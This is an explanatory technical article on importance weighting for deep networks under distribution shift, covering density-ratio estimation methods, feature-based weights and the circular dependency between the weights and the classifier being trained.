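# Importance weighting for deep networks under distribution shift, and why the weights depend on the classifier being trained

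## What does importance weighting do, and how are the weights usually estimated?

Importance weighting is a standard remedy in machine learning for distribution shift, where the data a model is trained on differ systematically from the data it is later used on. It assigns each training example a number, the importance weight, and multiplies the example's error by that number during training. Kinds of examples that are too rare in the training data then count for more, and kinds that are too common count for less. Survey statisticians correct lopsided samples in much the same way.

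Such mismatches are common. *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data* (Huang, Smola and colleagues, 2006) gives the example of a model that learns to diagnose breast cancer from the records of a screening programme. Many of the women had been screened in the preceding few years, so the records contain very few cancers. The women's ages also don't match those of the general population, on whom doctors would use the model.

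### The identity behind the method

A classifier is a function that takes an input x, such as a photograph, and predicts its label y, such as "cat". A loss function scores each prediction, with lower scores for better ones. The usual loss for deep networks is the cross-entropy. The network assigns a probability to each possible label, and the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct one. A probability of 82% on the correct label gives a loss of about 0.2, and 37% gives a loss of about 1. The risk of a classifier is its mean loss over a distribution of examples.

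The labelled training data come from the training distribution, with density p(x, y), while the classifier is used on data from the test distribution, with density q(x, y). The goal is a low mean loss under q, called the test risk, but ordinary training reduces the mean loss on data from p, called the training risk. If p and q are equal, as textbook theory assumes, enough data closes the gap between the two risks. If they differ, ordinary training minimises the wrong risk, and Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Transfer Learning* that more training data will not in general lead to the best classifier.

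The repair is one line of algebra. Write the test risk as an integral, then multiply and divide by p:

test risk = ∫ q(x, y) · loss(x, y) = ∫ p(x, y) · [q(x, y) / p(x, y)] · loss(x, y)

The right-hand side is a mean over the training distribution, with each loss multiplied by the importance weight, or density ratio, w(x, y) = q(x, y) / p(x, y). The equality holds exactly for any loss and any classifier. In practice, we average w · loss over the n training examples. For a classifier chosen in advance, this average is an unbiased estimate of the test risk.

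The one condition is that the support of q, the set of examples to which q gives non-zero density, must lie inside the support of p. Otherwise the weight would require dividing by zero. Any example that can occur in testing must therefore be able to occur in training, since no weight can replace examples that nobody collected. An example that occurs in training but never in testing does no harm, because it gets weight zero.

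Take a task with two classes. In training, 90% of the examples belong to class A and 10% to class B, while in testing the classes are equally common. Within each class the examples look the same in both. Every A then has weight 0.5/0.9 = 5/9, and every B has weight 0.5/0.1 = 5. Suppose that the current classifier has a mean loss of 0.2 on A and 1.0 on B:

- training risk: 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.28
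- test risk: 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.6
- weighted training risk: 0.9 × 5/9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 5 × 1.0 = 0.6

The test risk is more than twice the unweighted figure. Training on the unweighted risk can also make the classifier worse on the test distribution. A change that lowers the loss on A by 0.1 and raises the loss on B by 0.5 would lower the training risk by 0.04 but raise the test risk by 0.2. An optimiser that minimises only the training risk would accept this change.

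The weights in the example average to 1 over the training distribution (0.9 × 5/9 + 0.1 × 5 = 1). Importance weights always average to 1 because q is a probability distribution and sums to 1. Some methods for estimating weights impose this average as a constraint, exactly or approximately.

### Kinds of shift

The joint density of inputs and labels factors either into the density of inputs times the probability of a label given the input, or into the class proportions times the density of inputs within each class. Each named kind of shift assumes that one of these factors is the same in the training and test data, so that factor cancels out of the weight.

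| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays fixed | Importance weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | the distribution of inputs | the probability of each label given the input | q(x) / p(x) |
| Label shift | the class proportions | the distribution of inputs within each class | q(y) / p(y) |
| Label noise | the probability of each label given the input, because some training labels are wrong | the distribution of inputs | q(y given x) / p(y given x) |
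| Joint shift | possibly everything | nothing in particular | q(x, y) / p(x, y) |

A self-driving car trained in good weather and then used in bad weather is approximately a case of covariate shift, because the images change but a pedestrian should still be labeled a pedestrian. The 90/10 example is label shift, as is a disease becoming more common while its symptoms stay the same.

Under label noise, perfect weights would remove the mislabeled examples and scale up the rest. Suppose every image has one right label and 40% of the training labels are wrong. Given an image, the right label has probability 1 in testing and 0.6 in training, so a correctly labeled example has weight 1/0.6, or 5/3. A wrong label never occurs in testing, so a mislabeled example has weight 0.

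Assuming the wrong kind of shift can cause errors that go unnoticed. If the problem is label noise but someone assumes covariate shift, they will compare the inputs, find no difference, and set every weight to 1, which corrects nothing. Treating the problem as joint shift avoids this error because it assumes nothing about the kind of shift, but Lu and colleagues call labelled examples from the test distribution essential in that case. These examples, usually few, form the validation set.

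### When weighting helps, and what it costs

Much of the later work starts from Shimodaira (2000), *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. Shimodaira found that the best weights depend on whether the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces the true relation between inputs and outputs. The density ratio is the best weight for a misspecified model as the sample grows without limit, but equal weights are best for a correctly specified model, so importance weighting is a mild mistake in that case. At moderate sample sizes, the best choice lies somewhere between these two.

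An example that Huang and colleagues borrowed from Shimodaira shows why. A straight line is fitted to data from y = −x + x³ plus noise. The training inputs are normally distributed with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, and the test inputs with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3. The best line for the training inputs has a slope of 0.5, because many of them lie where the cubic has started to climb, while the best line for the test inputs has a slope of −0.73. In the experiment, the unweighted line predicted the test points very badly. Weighting moves the fit toward the best line for the test inputs. A training point at x = 1, for example, gets a weight of about 0.01, so it barely affects the fit. A cubic model would not need this correction, since the same cubic is best everywhere.

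Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008) argued in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation* that using a very flexible model does not remove the need for weights in practice. Such models have enormous variance on limited data, so one wants a model that is flexible enough but not too flexible. The usual way to find one is cross-validation, which scores candidate models on held-out training data, and under covariate shift those scores are biased unless one weights them. This was a good argument in 2008, but it is less convincing for deep networks, which often fit every training example and still predict well.

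The early experiments fit Shimodaira's account. *Covariate shift and local learning by distribution matching* (Gretton, Smola and colleagues, 2009) reports that reweighting gave its largest and most consistent gains when the learning algorithm produced a simpler model than the data seemed to require.

The argument that a flexible enough model doesn't need weighting applies to covariate shift, where the relation between input and label is the same in training and testing. The argument is much weaker elsewhere. Label shift, for example, changes that relation. In the 90/10 example, an ambiguous image that is equally typical of A and B is a B 10% of the time in training but 50% of the time in testing. A perfectly specified model will learn the 10% probability, which is wrong for the test data. Label noise makes the problem worse, because a flexible model can also learn the wrong labels.

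Weighting increases variance. With 1,000 training examples in the 90/10 task, about 100 are B's, and these 100 determine half of the weighted risk. By a common rule of thumb, the effective size of a weighted sample is (Σw)² / Σw², which is 360 here. Weighting therefore reduces precision about as much as discarding 640 of the 1,000 examples would.

The effective sample size falls quickly as the shift grows. Suppose p is a normal distribution and q is the same distribution moved to the right. A move of one standard deviation leaves an effective sample size of 37% of the original. Two standard deviations leave 1.8%, and three leave about 0.01%, or one example in 8,000. Even for this simple shift, the density ratio has no upper limit. According to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), much of the existing work assumes that the ratio is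 either bounded or known exactly.

A standard compromise, which Lu and colleagues also describe, is to flatten the weights by raising them to a power γ between 0 and 1. Setting γ = 0 makes every weight 1, and γ = 1 gives the full correction. In the 90/10 task, γ = 1/2 changes the weights from 5/9 and 5 to about 0.75 and 2.24. Each B then counts three times as much as an A instead of nine times, as if the test classes were split 75/25. With these weights rescaled to average 1, the estimated risk is 0.40, between the uncorrected 0.28 and the correct 0.6, and the effective sample size rises from 360 to 800. Flattening adds some bias but makes the estimate much more stable, so it may well be better than full correction when the sample is small.

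### Estimating the weights

In practice, p and q are unknown, so the ratio that gives the weights has to be estimated from samples of each. Classic importance weighting first estimates the weights, then holds them fixed during weighted training.

The most direct way to estimate the weights is to estimate both densities and divide. Kernel density estimation, for instance, estimates a density by putting a small bump on every data point and adding up the bumps. Huang and colleagues objected that where p is small, a small error in p makes a large error in the ratio. If the true value of p is 0.01 and the estimate is 0.001, the weight is ten times too large. Density estimation also tends to need exponentially more examples as the number of dimensions grows.

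A year later Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues measured the effect of dimension in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*. Their training inputs followed a standard normal distribution in d dimensions, and their test inputs followed the same distribution with its mean moved by 1 along the first axis. The true weight, exp(x₁ − ½), depends only on the first coordinate, x₁, so it is the same function whether d is 1 or 20. With 100 training and 1,000 test inputs, the error of the density-based weights rose sharply as d grew. Methods that estimated the ratio directly did better, given sensible settings. On nine benchmark data sets with 7 to 21 dimensions, the density-based weights gave test errors that averaged 7% higher than those with no weighting.

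*Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (Adil and Błasiok, 2025) proves that estimating the two densities separately and taking their ratio can work, at least for estimating the mean of a bounded function (such as the loss of a fixed classifier) over the test distribution. Both densities have to belong to a family that algorithms can learn efficiently, the ratio has to stay below some bound B for nearly all examples, and the estimate of p has to be B times more accurate than the estimate of q. The method also discards examples whose estimated ratio is too large. For bell-shaped distributions, the number of samples needed then grows with the square of the dimension, not exponentially. But nobody has such a family for photographs, so for images the theorem mainly corrects the common belief that separate density estimation can't work.

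#### Kernel mean matching

The direct methods estimate the weights without estimating the densities. Huang and colleagues proposed the best known of them, kernel mean matching, in 2006. It uses a kernel K(x, x′), which measures the similarity between two inputs. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²), which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The width σ controls how quickly it falls. The kernel corresponds to a long, possibly infinite list of features of each input, and with a suitable kernel, the mean of these features over a distribution uniquely determines the distribution. The method therefore looks for weights that make the weighted mean of the training features equal to the mean of the test features.

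With n training inputs xᵢ and m test inputs zₖ, the problem comes down to this:

minimise ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) − Σᵢ κᵢ wᵢ, where κᵢ = (n/m) Σₖ K(xᵢ, zₖ)

subject to 0 ≤ wᵢ ≤ B for every i, and |Σᵢ wᵢ − n| ≤ nε

The number κᵢ is large when many test inputs lie near training input i, and the second term favours giving such inputs more weight. The first term penalises weight on training inputs that lie close together, since they represent the same region. The upper limit B keeps any single example from dominating, and the last constraint keeps the average weight within ε of 1. This is a quadratic program with a convex objective and linear constraints, so standard software can find its global minimum.

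With unlimited data, a suitable kernel and the support condition, the solution is exactly the density ratio. With finite data, the result is weaker. Under the true weights, the gap between the two feature means is at most proportional to √(B²/n + 1/m). The input dimension, which is large for images, does not appear in this bound, but Huang and colleagues note that the bound does not guarantee estimated weights close to the true ones. Many sets of weights can match the means about equally well.

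Still, on small tabular problems, the method improved on unweighted training in all 23 further benchmark experiments. It was the most accurate method in 13 of them, sometimes outperforming weights computed from the true sampling probabilities.

#### KLIEP and least-squares fitting

Kernel mean matching produces weights only for the training examples. Sugiyama and colleagues pointed out that without a function w(x) that can be evaluated on new inputs, there is no straightforward way to cross-validate the kernel width, which affects the results. Their method, the Kullback-Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP), fits such a function. It models the weight as a sum of up to 100 Gaussian kernels with non-negative coefficients. The kernels are centred on test inputs because the weights tend to be large there.

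If w is right, then w(x)p(x) is the test density. KLIEP chooses the coefficients that minimise the Kullback-Leibler divergence from q to w·p, a measure of how far apart two distributions are that is zero only when they coincide. The divergence splits into a part that does not involve w, which one can drop, and minus the mean of log w over the test distribution. What remains is:

maximise Σₖ log w(zₖ) subject to Σᵢ w(xᵢ) = n, with all coefficients ≥ 0

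The objective uses only the test inputs and increases w where they lie. The training inputs enter through the constraint, which stops w from growing without limit. This problem is also convex. To choose the width, one holds out some of the test inputs and picks the width that gives the highest log w on them.

Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama (2009), in *A Least-squares Approach to Direct Importance Estimation*, kept the sum of kernels and replaced the divergence by a squared error. Least-squares importance fitting minimises ½(w − q/p)², averaged over the training distribution. That looks circular, since q/p is the unknown. But when one expands the square, the cross term is the training mean of w · q/p, which by the same identity as before is the test mean of w. The term with only q/p in it is a constant. So the objective becomes

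½ · (mean of w² over training inputs) − (mean of w over test inputs)

plus a small penalty on the size of the coefficients, which again have to be non-negative. This is another quadratic program, in at most 100 unknowns instead of n. The authors also offered a shortcut, uLSIF, that ignores the non-negativity constraint, solves one system of linear equations and then sets any negative coefficient to zero. It was about as accurate as the best existing method and faster than the others.

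#### A classifier that tells training from test

One can also get the ratio from a classifier, though a different one from the classifier that the weights are for. Pool the training and test inputs, forget the original labels, and train a model such as logistic regression to predict which sample each input came from. Bickel, Brückner and Scheffer (2009), in *Discriminative Learning Under Covariate Shift*, derived the weight from its output with Bayes' rule:

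w(x) = (n/m) · P(test given x) / P(training given x)

The attraction is that a single yes-or-no probability replaces two densities in many dimensions. The weakness is in the division. If the model puts the probability of "test" at 99.5% where 99% would be right, the weight doubles, from 99 to 199. *KMM-CP* (2026) lists this sensitivity to calibration among the known drawbacks, along with high variance where the two samples barely overlap. Guarantees came late. Adil and Błasiok describe theirs as the first for logistic regression in this role, and the number of samples in it grows as the eighth power of the desired precision. Halving the error multiplies the bound by 256. (It is an upper bound, and practice is presumably kinder.)

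#### How the four compare

On the 90/10 task, with the class itself as the input and unlimited data, all four methods give a = 5/9 and b = 5, where a and b are the weights of A and B. Kernel mean matching, with a kernel that treats A and B as completely dissimilar, sets 0.9a and 0.1b both equal to 0.5. KLIEP maximises ½ log a + ½ log b subject to 0.9a + 0.1b = 1. Least-squares fitting minimises ½(0.9a² + 0.1b²) − ½(a + b). The fourth method uses the odds that an example from an equal mixture of training and test data came from the test data. Five out of six B's did, which gives odds of 5, and five out of fourteen A's did, which gives odds of 5/9.

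The methods give different results on finite samples. In the nine benchmarks of Sugiyama and colleagues, with the error of unweighted training set to 1, KLIEP averaged 0.94 and logistic regression 1.06. Kernel mean matching averaged 1.00, 0.98 or 1.20, depending on the kernel width. Sugiyama and colleagues invented KLIEP, so the ranking deserves some caution. The spread for kernel mean matching is probably more useful, because one bad kernel width made weighting clearly worse than not weighting at all. The gains were also strikingly small, given that the problems had about 20 dimensions or fewer.

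Under covariate shift, all four methods need only the training inputs and a sample of unlabelled test inputs, which is easy to collect. Inputs alone are useless for label noise, because their distribution has not changed. Under label noise or joint shift, the estimator has to compare pairs of input and label, so the test sample has to be a labelled validation set. Classic methods, such as that of Sugiyama and colleagues, assumed few training inputs and a great many test inputs. *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) assumes the reverse, with a large training set and a tiny validation set.

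### Why raw pixels are a poor basis

In their usual form with Gaussian kernels, kernel mean matching, KLIEP and least-squares fitting use the inputs only through the distances between them. Distances between patients are informative when each is described by a handful of medical measurements, but distances between photographs mostly aren't. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) makes the related point that the user typically chooses the basis functions for KLIEP and least-squares fitting in advance, and the method does not learn them.

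A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, and the ordinary Euclidean distance between two images counts them all equally. Shifting a picture of a cat two pixels to the left, or dimming the light, can put it further from the original than a picture of a dog in front of the same background. This happens because lighting, position and background affect most of the pixels, while a change in what the picture shows can have a much smaller effect on the distance.

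High dimensionality also makes the shift hard to detect from distances between points. In a 3,072-dimensional version of the bell-shaped distributions from the experiment above, the squared distance between two random training points averages 6,144 with a standard deviation of about 157, so nearly all pairs are about equally far apart. Between a training point and a test point, the average is 6,145. The shift raises the average by only 1, less than a hundredth of the standard deviation, so an estimator that uses only distances would have to average over an enormous number of pairs to detect it.

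In the extreme case where all distinct images are equally far apart, kernel mean matching gives every training image the same weight, which is equivalent to ordinary training. K(xᵢ, xⱼ) has the same value for every pair of distinct images, and κᵢ is the same for every training image. The objective then depends only on the total of the weights and the sum of their squares, and for any given total the sum of squares is smallest when all the weights are equal. Changing the width σ does not help, because K still has the same value for every pair.

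Distances between real images vary more than in the calculation, because neighbouring pixels resemble each other and a photograph therefore has far fewer effective dimensions than pixels. But much of that variation still comes from lighting and background.

A classifier that distinguishes training images from test images does not depend on pixel distances, and a deep network could be used for this. But a flexible network can separate a small validation set from a large training set by memorising the validation set, or by using an irrelevant feature such as the camera's compression, and the estimated odds then approach zero or infinity.

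Fang and colleagues report that importance weighting works for low-dimensional data and linear models but often degrades with complex data and deep models. The identity still holds for images, but the estimate of the ratio fails. The estimators need a representation of images in which distance reflects content, and the obvious source is a network that has already learned to tell the classes apart.

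## Why does estimating the weights depend on the classifier being trained?

The classifier needs weights to train for the test distribution, but a weight estimator that takes its features from the classifier needs the classifier to be trained first. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Deep Learning under Distribution Shift*, called this the circular dependency. It arises only if the estimator has to use the classifier's features, so they first explain why the estimator can't simply have its own deep network.

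### Why not give the weights their own network?

Fang and colleagues begin by arguing that estimating the weights is not necessarily easier than classifying. A classifier takes an image of d numbers as input. The weight function takes the same d numbers plus the label, which adds one more number, or k more if each of the k classes gets its own number. They conclude that a problem that needs a deep classifier also needs an expressive model for the weights.

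The last step doesn't follow, because a function of many inputs can be simple. In the 90/10 task, the weight depends only on the label and takes two values, however hard it is to tell an A from a B in a picture. If the test photographs are just darker than the training ones, the weight depends only on brightness. One of the four NeurIPS reviewers of *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Deep Learning under Distribution Shift* (2020) called the passage "not really convincing". But some shifts do need an expressive model, and Fang and colleagues list three obstacles for those.

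Some methods, such as kernel mean matching, fit no function, so there is no model to make deeper.

Other methods, such as KLIEP, do fit a function but require the weights to average 1 over the training data. Deep networks train on mini-batches, small random samples used to estimate parameter changes with little computation, and the constraint doesn't hold for each batch. In the 90/10 task, a batch of 100 examples contains about 10 B's, give or take 3. The true weights average 0.87 in a batch with 7 B's and 1.13 in a batch with 13. Forcing the weights in every batch to average 1 would therefore distort even correct weights.

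Finally, the most powerful networks are designed for classification, and Fang and colleagues consider them hard to train on weight-estimation objectives even without the constraint.

Each obstacle applies to some of the classic methods, but none applies to all of them. Least-squares fitting doesn't constrain the average weight, as the review by Lu and colleagues (largely the same group) shows, and the objective it minimizes is a difference of two plain averages, which mini-batches estimate without bias. A classifier that distinguishes training inputs from test inputs avoids all three obstacles, because it is a function, needs no constraint, and is trained by ordinary classification. The reviewer who doubted the counting argument also asked Fang and colleagues for references on the missing model and the constraint, but the published reference list has none.

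A separate network could in principle estimate the weights, but Fang and colleagues instead applied the estimator to features from the classifier. This works only if the weights computed from the features equal those computed from the original data.

### When features preserve the weights

Let π be a feature map that turns an example (x, y) into features z = π(x, y), and let p(z) and q(z) be the densities of those features in training and testing. Theorem 1 of Fang and colleagues states that if π is fixed, deterministic and invertible, then

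q(x, y) / p(x, y) = q(z) / p(z)

To prove it, take a small region N around the example, and let π(N) be the set of features of all examples in N. Because π is invertible, no example outside N has features in π(N). An example therefore lies in N exactly when its features lie in π(N), and the two events have the same probability, both in training and in testing:

p(x, y) · volume of N ≈ p(z) · volume of π(N)

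q(x, y) · volume of N ≈ q(z) · volume of π(N)

Dividing the second line by the first cancels the volumes, and for continuous densities the approximation becomes exact as N shrinks to a point. For example, doubling every pixel value spreads both distributions over a larger space, so both densities fall by the same factor and their ratio stays the same.

Keeping the map fixed means freezing the network while estimating the weights. Otherwise, one would compare training features from one map with test features from another. Keeping it deterministic rules out dropout, which switches off random units of the network during training and would give the same image different features each time. Invertibility, which requires that no two examples share the same features, is by far the hardest condition to meet.

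Fang and colleagues used a network whose last hidden layer outputs 64 numbers for each colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. Any continuous map from the whole 3,072-dimensional space of such images to 64 dimensions gives some different images the same features. Fang and colleagues therefore assume that the data occupy only a thin part of the space. For example, photographs of a single object on a turntable, lit by a lamp that moves up and down, each have thousands of pixels, but two numbers, the angle of the turntable and the height of the lamp, determine all of them. Such a set of images is called a manifold, and this one has two dimensions.

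An invertible map from the manifold to the feature layer can exist if the manifold has no more dimensions than the layer. Fang and colleagues argue that a classifier's layers provide such a map only if the classifier is reasonably good, because its layers then compress the data back to the manifold. Estimating the weights therefore requires a reasonably good classifier, which is itself trained using the weights. They present this circular dependence as their major theoretical contribution.

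(The proof needs a small repair here. A thin manifold has zero volume in pixel space, so images on it have no ordinary density there. It is enough to define the weight as the limit of the test probability of N divided by its training probability. Both probabilities carry over to π(N) as before, and the volumes never enter.)

The step from invertibility to a good classifier is the weakest in the argument. The identity map, which leaves every image unchanged, meets the theorem's condition but doesn't classify anything. The same is true of a normalising flow, a type of network that is invertible by construction. Accuracy doesn't make a map invertible either, since a perfect classifier could give every cat the same features. Fang and colleagues concede much of this. They write that one can't be sure the manifold exists or check its dimension, and that confirming invertibility is computationally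 hard. One of the feature maps they propose is the classifier's loss, which reduces each example to a single number and is therefore very far from invertible.

### What happens when features merge examples

Suppose, then, that several examples share the feature value z. The test probability of z is the sum of q over those examples, and for each of them q equals w · p, where w is the true weight. Hence

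q(z) / p(z) = Σ w(x, y) · p(x, y) / Σ p(x, y)

where both sums run over the examples with features z. (For continuous data, integrals replace the sums.) The right-hand side is the average of the true weight over the training examples that have those features. This holds for any fixed, deterministic feature map, invertible or not.

Theorem 1 is the special case in which only one example has each feature value, so the average contains a single term. The feature weights are also exact whenever all examples with the same features have the same weight, so invertibility is sufficient but not necessary.

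When the true weights differ within a group, averaging replaces them with a single feature weight. The feature weights still average 1 overall, but their variance is lower than that of the true weights by the average variance within the groups. This makes the shift look milder than it is, and more data won't help, because the averaging removes that variance before any estimation.

An example with four inputs shows both outcomes. Suppose the task is to tell cats from dogs, and most of the training photographs were taken during the day, while most of the test photographs were taken at night.

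| Input | Training probability | Test probability | True weight | Weight after merging by animal | Weight after merging by lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: cat by day | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2: cat at night | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 3: dog by day | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 4: dog at night | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

A perfect classifier might merge 1 with 2 and 3 with 4. Each group then has probability 0.5 in both training and testing, so every weight is 1 and the weights don't reflect the shift. Suppose the map instead merges 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. The daytime group has probability 0.8 in training and 0.2 in testing, so its weight is 0.25. The night group has 0.2 and 0.8, so its weight is 4. These are exactly the true weights, even though the map is not invertible and its features cannot distinguish a cat from a dog.

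The features have to keep whatever distinguishes training examples from test examples. Training a classifier doesn't directly encourage this, because recording the lighting as well as the animal lowers the loss only if the lighting helps identify the animal.

According to *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift*, wrong weights bias the risk by the training average of (true weight − estimated weight) · loss. If merging gives each example the average true weight of its group, this bias equals the covariance between the true weight and the loss within each group, averaged over the groups. It is zero if all examples within each group have the same loss.

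If a classifier's own final features merge day cats with night cats, it gives both the same prediction and the same loss, so the missing weights would not have changed its risk. But static importance weighting computes the weights from one network's features and uses them to train another network. Suppose the second network has a mean loss of 0.2 by day and 1.0 at night. Its test risk is 0.84, but the weighted estimate, with every weight equal to 1, is 0.36.

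Merging does more damage if the examples in a group have different labels. For example, inputs 1 and 2 might belong to different classes, and a network with few examples of input 2 might fail to separate them. Predicting the class of input 1 for both would then be wrong for 20% of the group in training and 80% in testing, yet weights estimated from the inputs alone would still be 1. A labelled validation set would reveal the problem, because the proportions of the two labels within the group would differ between training and testing.

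Classifier features are much better suited to label noise. Under label noise, training and test examples differ in whether the label matches the picture, which is close to what a classifier learns. Fang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after changing 30% of the labels in each class to one particular wrong class. Accuracy was 45.0% when kernel mean matching used the untransformed data and 74.6% when it used hidden-layer features from a classifier trained without weights. They describe these static features as only slightly better than none, which fits their results on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes) but not this one. On CIFAR-10, at least, a classifier trained on the wrong distribution already supplied useful features, so the circular dependence between the weights and the classifier is less of a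 problem than it sounds.

The paper's main experiments cover label noise and label shift, but not covariate shift. Two NeurIPS reviewers objected to this omission, and one considered the paper incomplete without covariate shift experiments. The objection matters because a good classifier is most likely to discard the relevant information under covariate shift, as in the day and night example.

### Networks trained only to estimate the ratio

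The true weights depend only on the training and test distributions. Their estimates depend on a classifier only if the estimator uses that classifier's features. The circular dependency is therefore a claim about what works in practice, and one can test it by training a deep network only to estimate the weights.

In *Non-Negative Bregman Divergence Minimization for Deep Direct Density Ratio Estimation*, Kato and Teshima (2020) modeled the density ratio with a deep network trained in mini-batches. They built on the Bregman divergences, a family of objectives that covers kernel mean matching, KLIEP, least-squares fitting and logistic regression.

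Without further changes the training fails, much as Fang and colleagues expected. Least-squares fitting minimises half the mean of w² over the training inputs minus the mean of w over the test inputs. A network flexible enough to recognise individual images can output 0 on every training image and 1,000 on every test image in the sample, which brings the objective down to −1,000. The true weights in the four-input example give about −1.6. Kato and Teshima call this failure train-loss hacking. Capping the output doesn't prevent it, because the network then tends to output the cap on the test images.

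Their correction uses a rough upper limit on the true weight. Choose a number C smaller than 1 divided by the largest weight. Then p − C · q is never negative, and so neither is

½ · (mean of w² over the training distribution) − ½C · (mean of w² over the test distribution)

On finite samples, a network that memorises the images can make this quantity negative. Kato and Teshima split the objective into this quantity and a remainder, and replace the quantity with zero when its sample value is negative. The remainder is the test average of ½C · w² − w, which is lowest at w = 1/C, so raising outputs above 1/C no longer improves it. With C = 1/3, the memorising network above would score about +166,000 instead of −1,000.

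They tested the method on finding outliers in CIFAR-10. One class with 5,000 images counted as normal, and the task was to pick out the 1,000 normal images in a mixed set of 10,000. They ranked the images by the estimated ratio of the density of normal images to the density of the mixed set. They scored each ranking by the probability that a random normal image ranks above a random outlier, which is 0.5 for guessing. Averaged over the ten classes, the score was 0.75 for the uncorrected network and 0.91 for the corrected one. The choice of C affects the score, but C only has to be roughly right. With aeroplanes as the normal class, the score was 0.93 for an assumed upper limit of 3, 0.89 for a limit of 10 and 0.49 for a limit of 1.

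A deep network can therefore learn a useful ratio from raw pixels without first learning to classify the ten classes. Outlier detection is an easier test than importance weighting, though. Both samples were large, and only the ranking of the estimates mattered, whereas weighted training depends on their values.

Kato and Teshima also used the bell-shaped distributions used by Sugiyama and colleagues, drawing 1,000 examples from each. Setting every weight to 1 would give an expected squared error of about 1.72 over the training distribution, whatever the dimension. The corrected network's lowest error across settings was 0.83 in 10 dimensions and 1.63 in 100 dimensions, the latter hardly better than no weighting. The uncorrected network's error was 4.85, far worse than no weighting.

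Their experiments on covariate shift used Amazon product reviews and a kernel regression instead of a deep classifier. When trained on electronics reviews and tested on book reviews, the regression put 21.2% of pairs of reviews in the wrong order without weights. Kernel-based least-squares weights reduced this error to 20.0%, and the corrected network reduced it to 19.9%. The corrected network also reduced the error from 9.3% to 8.6% when both sets of reviews were about books. There was no shift to correct in that case, so some of the gain must have another cause. The uncorrected networks had the same error rates as no weighting for every pair of product types, presumably because they gave all the training reviews nearly equal weights.

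*Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* later trained a ratio network with a penalty on any departure from an average weight of 1. The penalty includes a multiplier that rises while the average is above 1 and falls while it is below, so the constraint is enforced gradually during training. In a one-dimensional test with a known answer, adding the constraint cut the error of the ratio from 0.127 to 0.094. Even the unconstrained network had an average very close to 1, which shows that weights can have the right average and still be wrong for individual examples.

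The same work then used census data to predict people's incomes in one US state from records in another. Weighting with the ratio network lowered the test error on four of five pairs of states, by 1.4% to 5.9% of its unweighted value, and raised it on the fifth, Florida to Alaska. KLIEP and least-squares fitting with default kernel settings gave all examples nearly equal weights, which is almost the same as not weighting them. The data were tables with 147 features per person, and the results may not carry over to images.

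Other recent methods are meant for larger inputs. *Learning To Sample From Diffusion Models Via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) obtains a ratio from a network that tells two samples apart, and describes this approach as effective in high dimensions. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) fits convolutional networks, the standard type for images, directly to a related ratio, and proves that the estimates converge as the sample grows. *CINDES* (2025) also relies on telling two samples apart, and argues for deep networks on the grounds that they adapt automatically to unknown low-dimensional structure in the density. If that is right, a network can exploit such structure without having learned to classify cats and dogs.

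The serious difficulty is how little data there is. *Projection Pursuit Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) notes that deep methods, including those of Fang and colleagues and of Kato and Teshima, depend on large training sets and need much more computation than simpler methods. The validation sets of Fang and colleagues contained 1,000 images in the label-noise experiments and only 10 per class in the label-shift experiments. A separate ratio network could easily memorise so few images.

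A classifier learns its features from the whole training set, here tens of thousands of labelled images. With those features, estimating the weights from the few test examples is a much smaller problem. This is a better reason to borrow features than any of the three obstacles, but it applies to any network trained on plenty of relevant data, and the classifier is just the one already available.

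## What do hidden-layer outputs and loss values reveal about the shift?

Fang and colleagues take two kinds of features from a classifier. The first is the outputs of the last hidden layer, which the final layer uses to compute the prediction. The second is the classifier's loss on each example, which is a single number. A shift can appear in either one without appearing in the other.

### Hidden-layer outputs

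A network computes its hidden-layer outputs from the image alone, so two copies of a photograph have the same outputs even if one is labelled "cat" and the other "dog". Weights computed from these outputs therefore compare only q(x) with p(x). That comparison is enough under covariate shift but useless under label noise, where the distribution of images doesn't change.

Fang and colleagues call attaching the label to the features as an extra number conceptually a bad idea, because distances between labels have nothing to do with distances between features. Suppose that having different labels adds 1 to the distance between two examples. If feature distances are typically around 100, the label hardly affects the total distance, but if they are around 0.01, the label determines almost all of it.

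Fang and colleagues split the weight into two factors instead:

q(x, y) / p(x, y) = [q(y) / p(y)] × [q(x given y) / p(x given y)]

Counting labels gives the class ratio q(y)/p(y). Kernel mean matching gives the within-class ratio, using the features of x instead of x itself. It runs once per class, so training images labelled "cat" are compared only with validation images labelled "cat". The weight is the product of the two ratios.

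This works well for label noise. In the experiment with 30% wrong labels, each mislabelled image gets the label of the next class. For example, mislabelled birds are called "cat", mislabelled cats are called "deer", and so on in a circle. Every label is still equally common, so the class ratios are all 1. But the training images labelled "cat" are 70% cats and 30% birds, while the validation images labelled "cat" are all cats. So the within-class ratio is 1/0.7, or about 1.43, for the cats and 0 for the birds. The features only have to separate birds from cats, which even a mediocre classifier's features mostly do.

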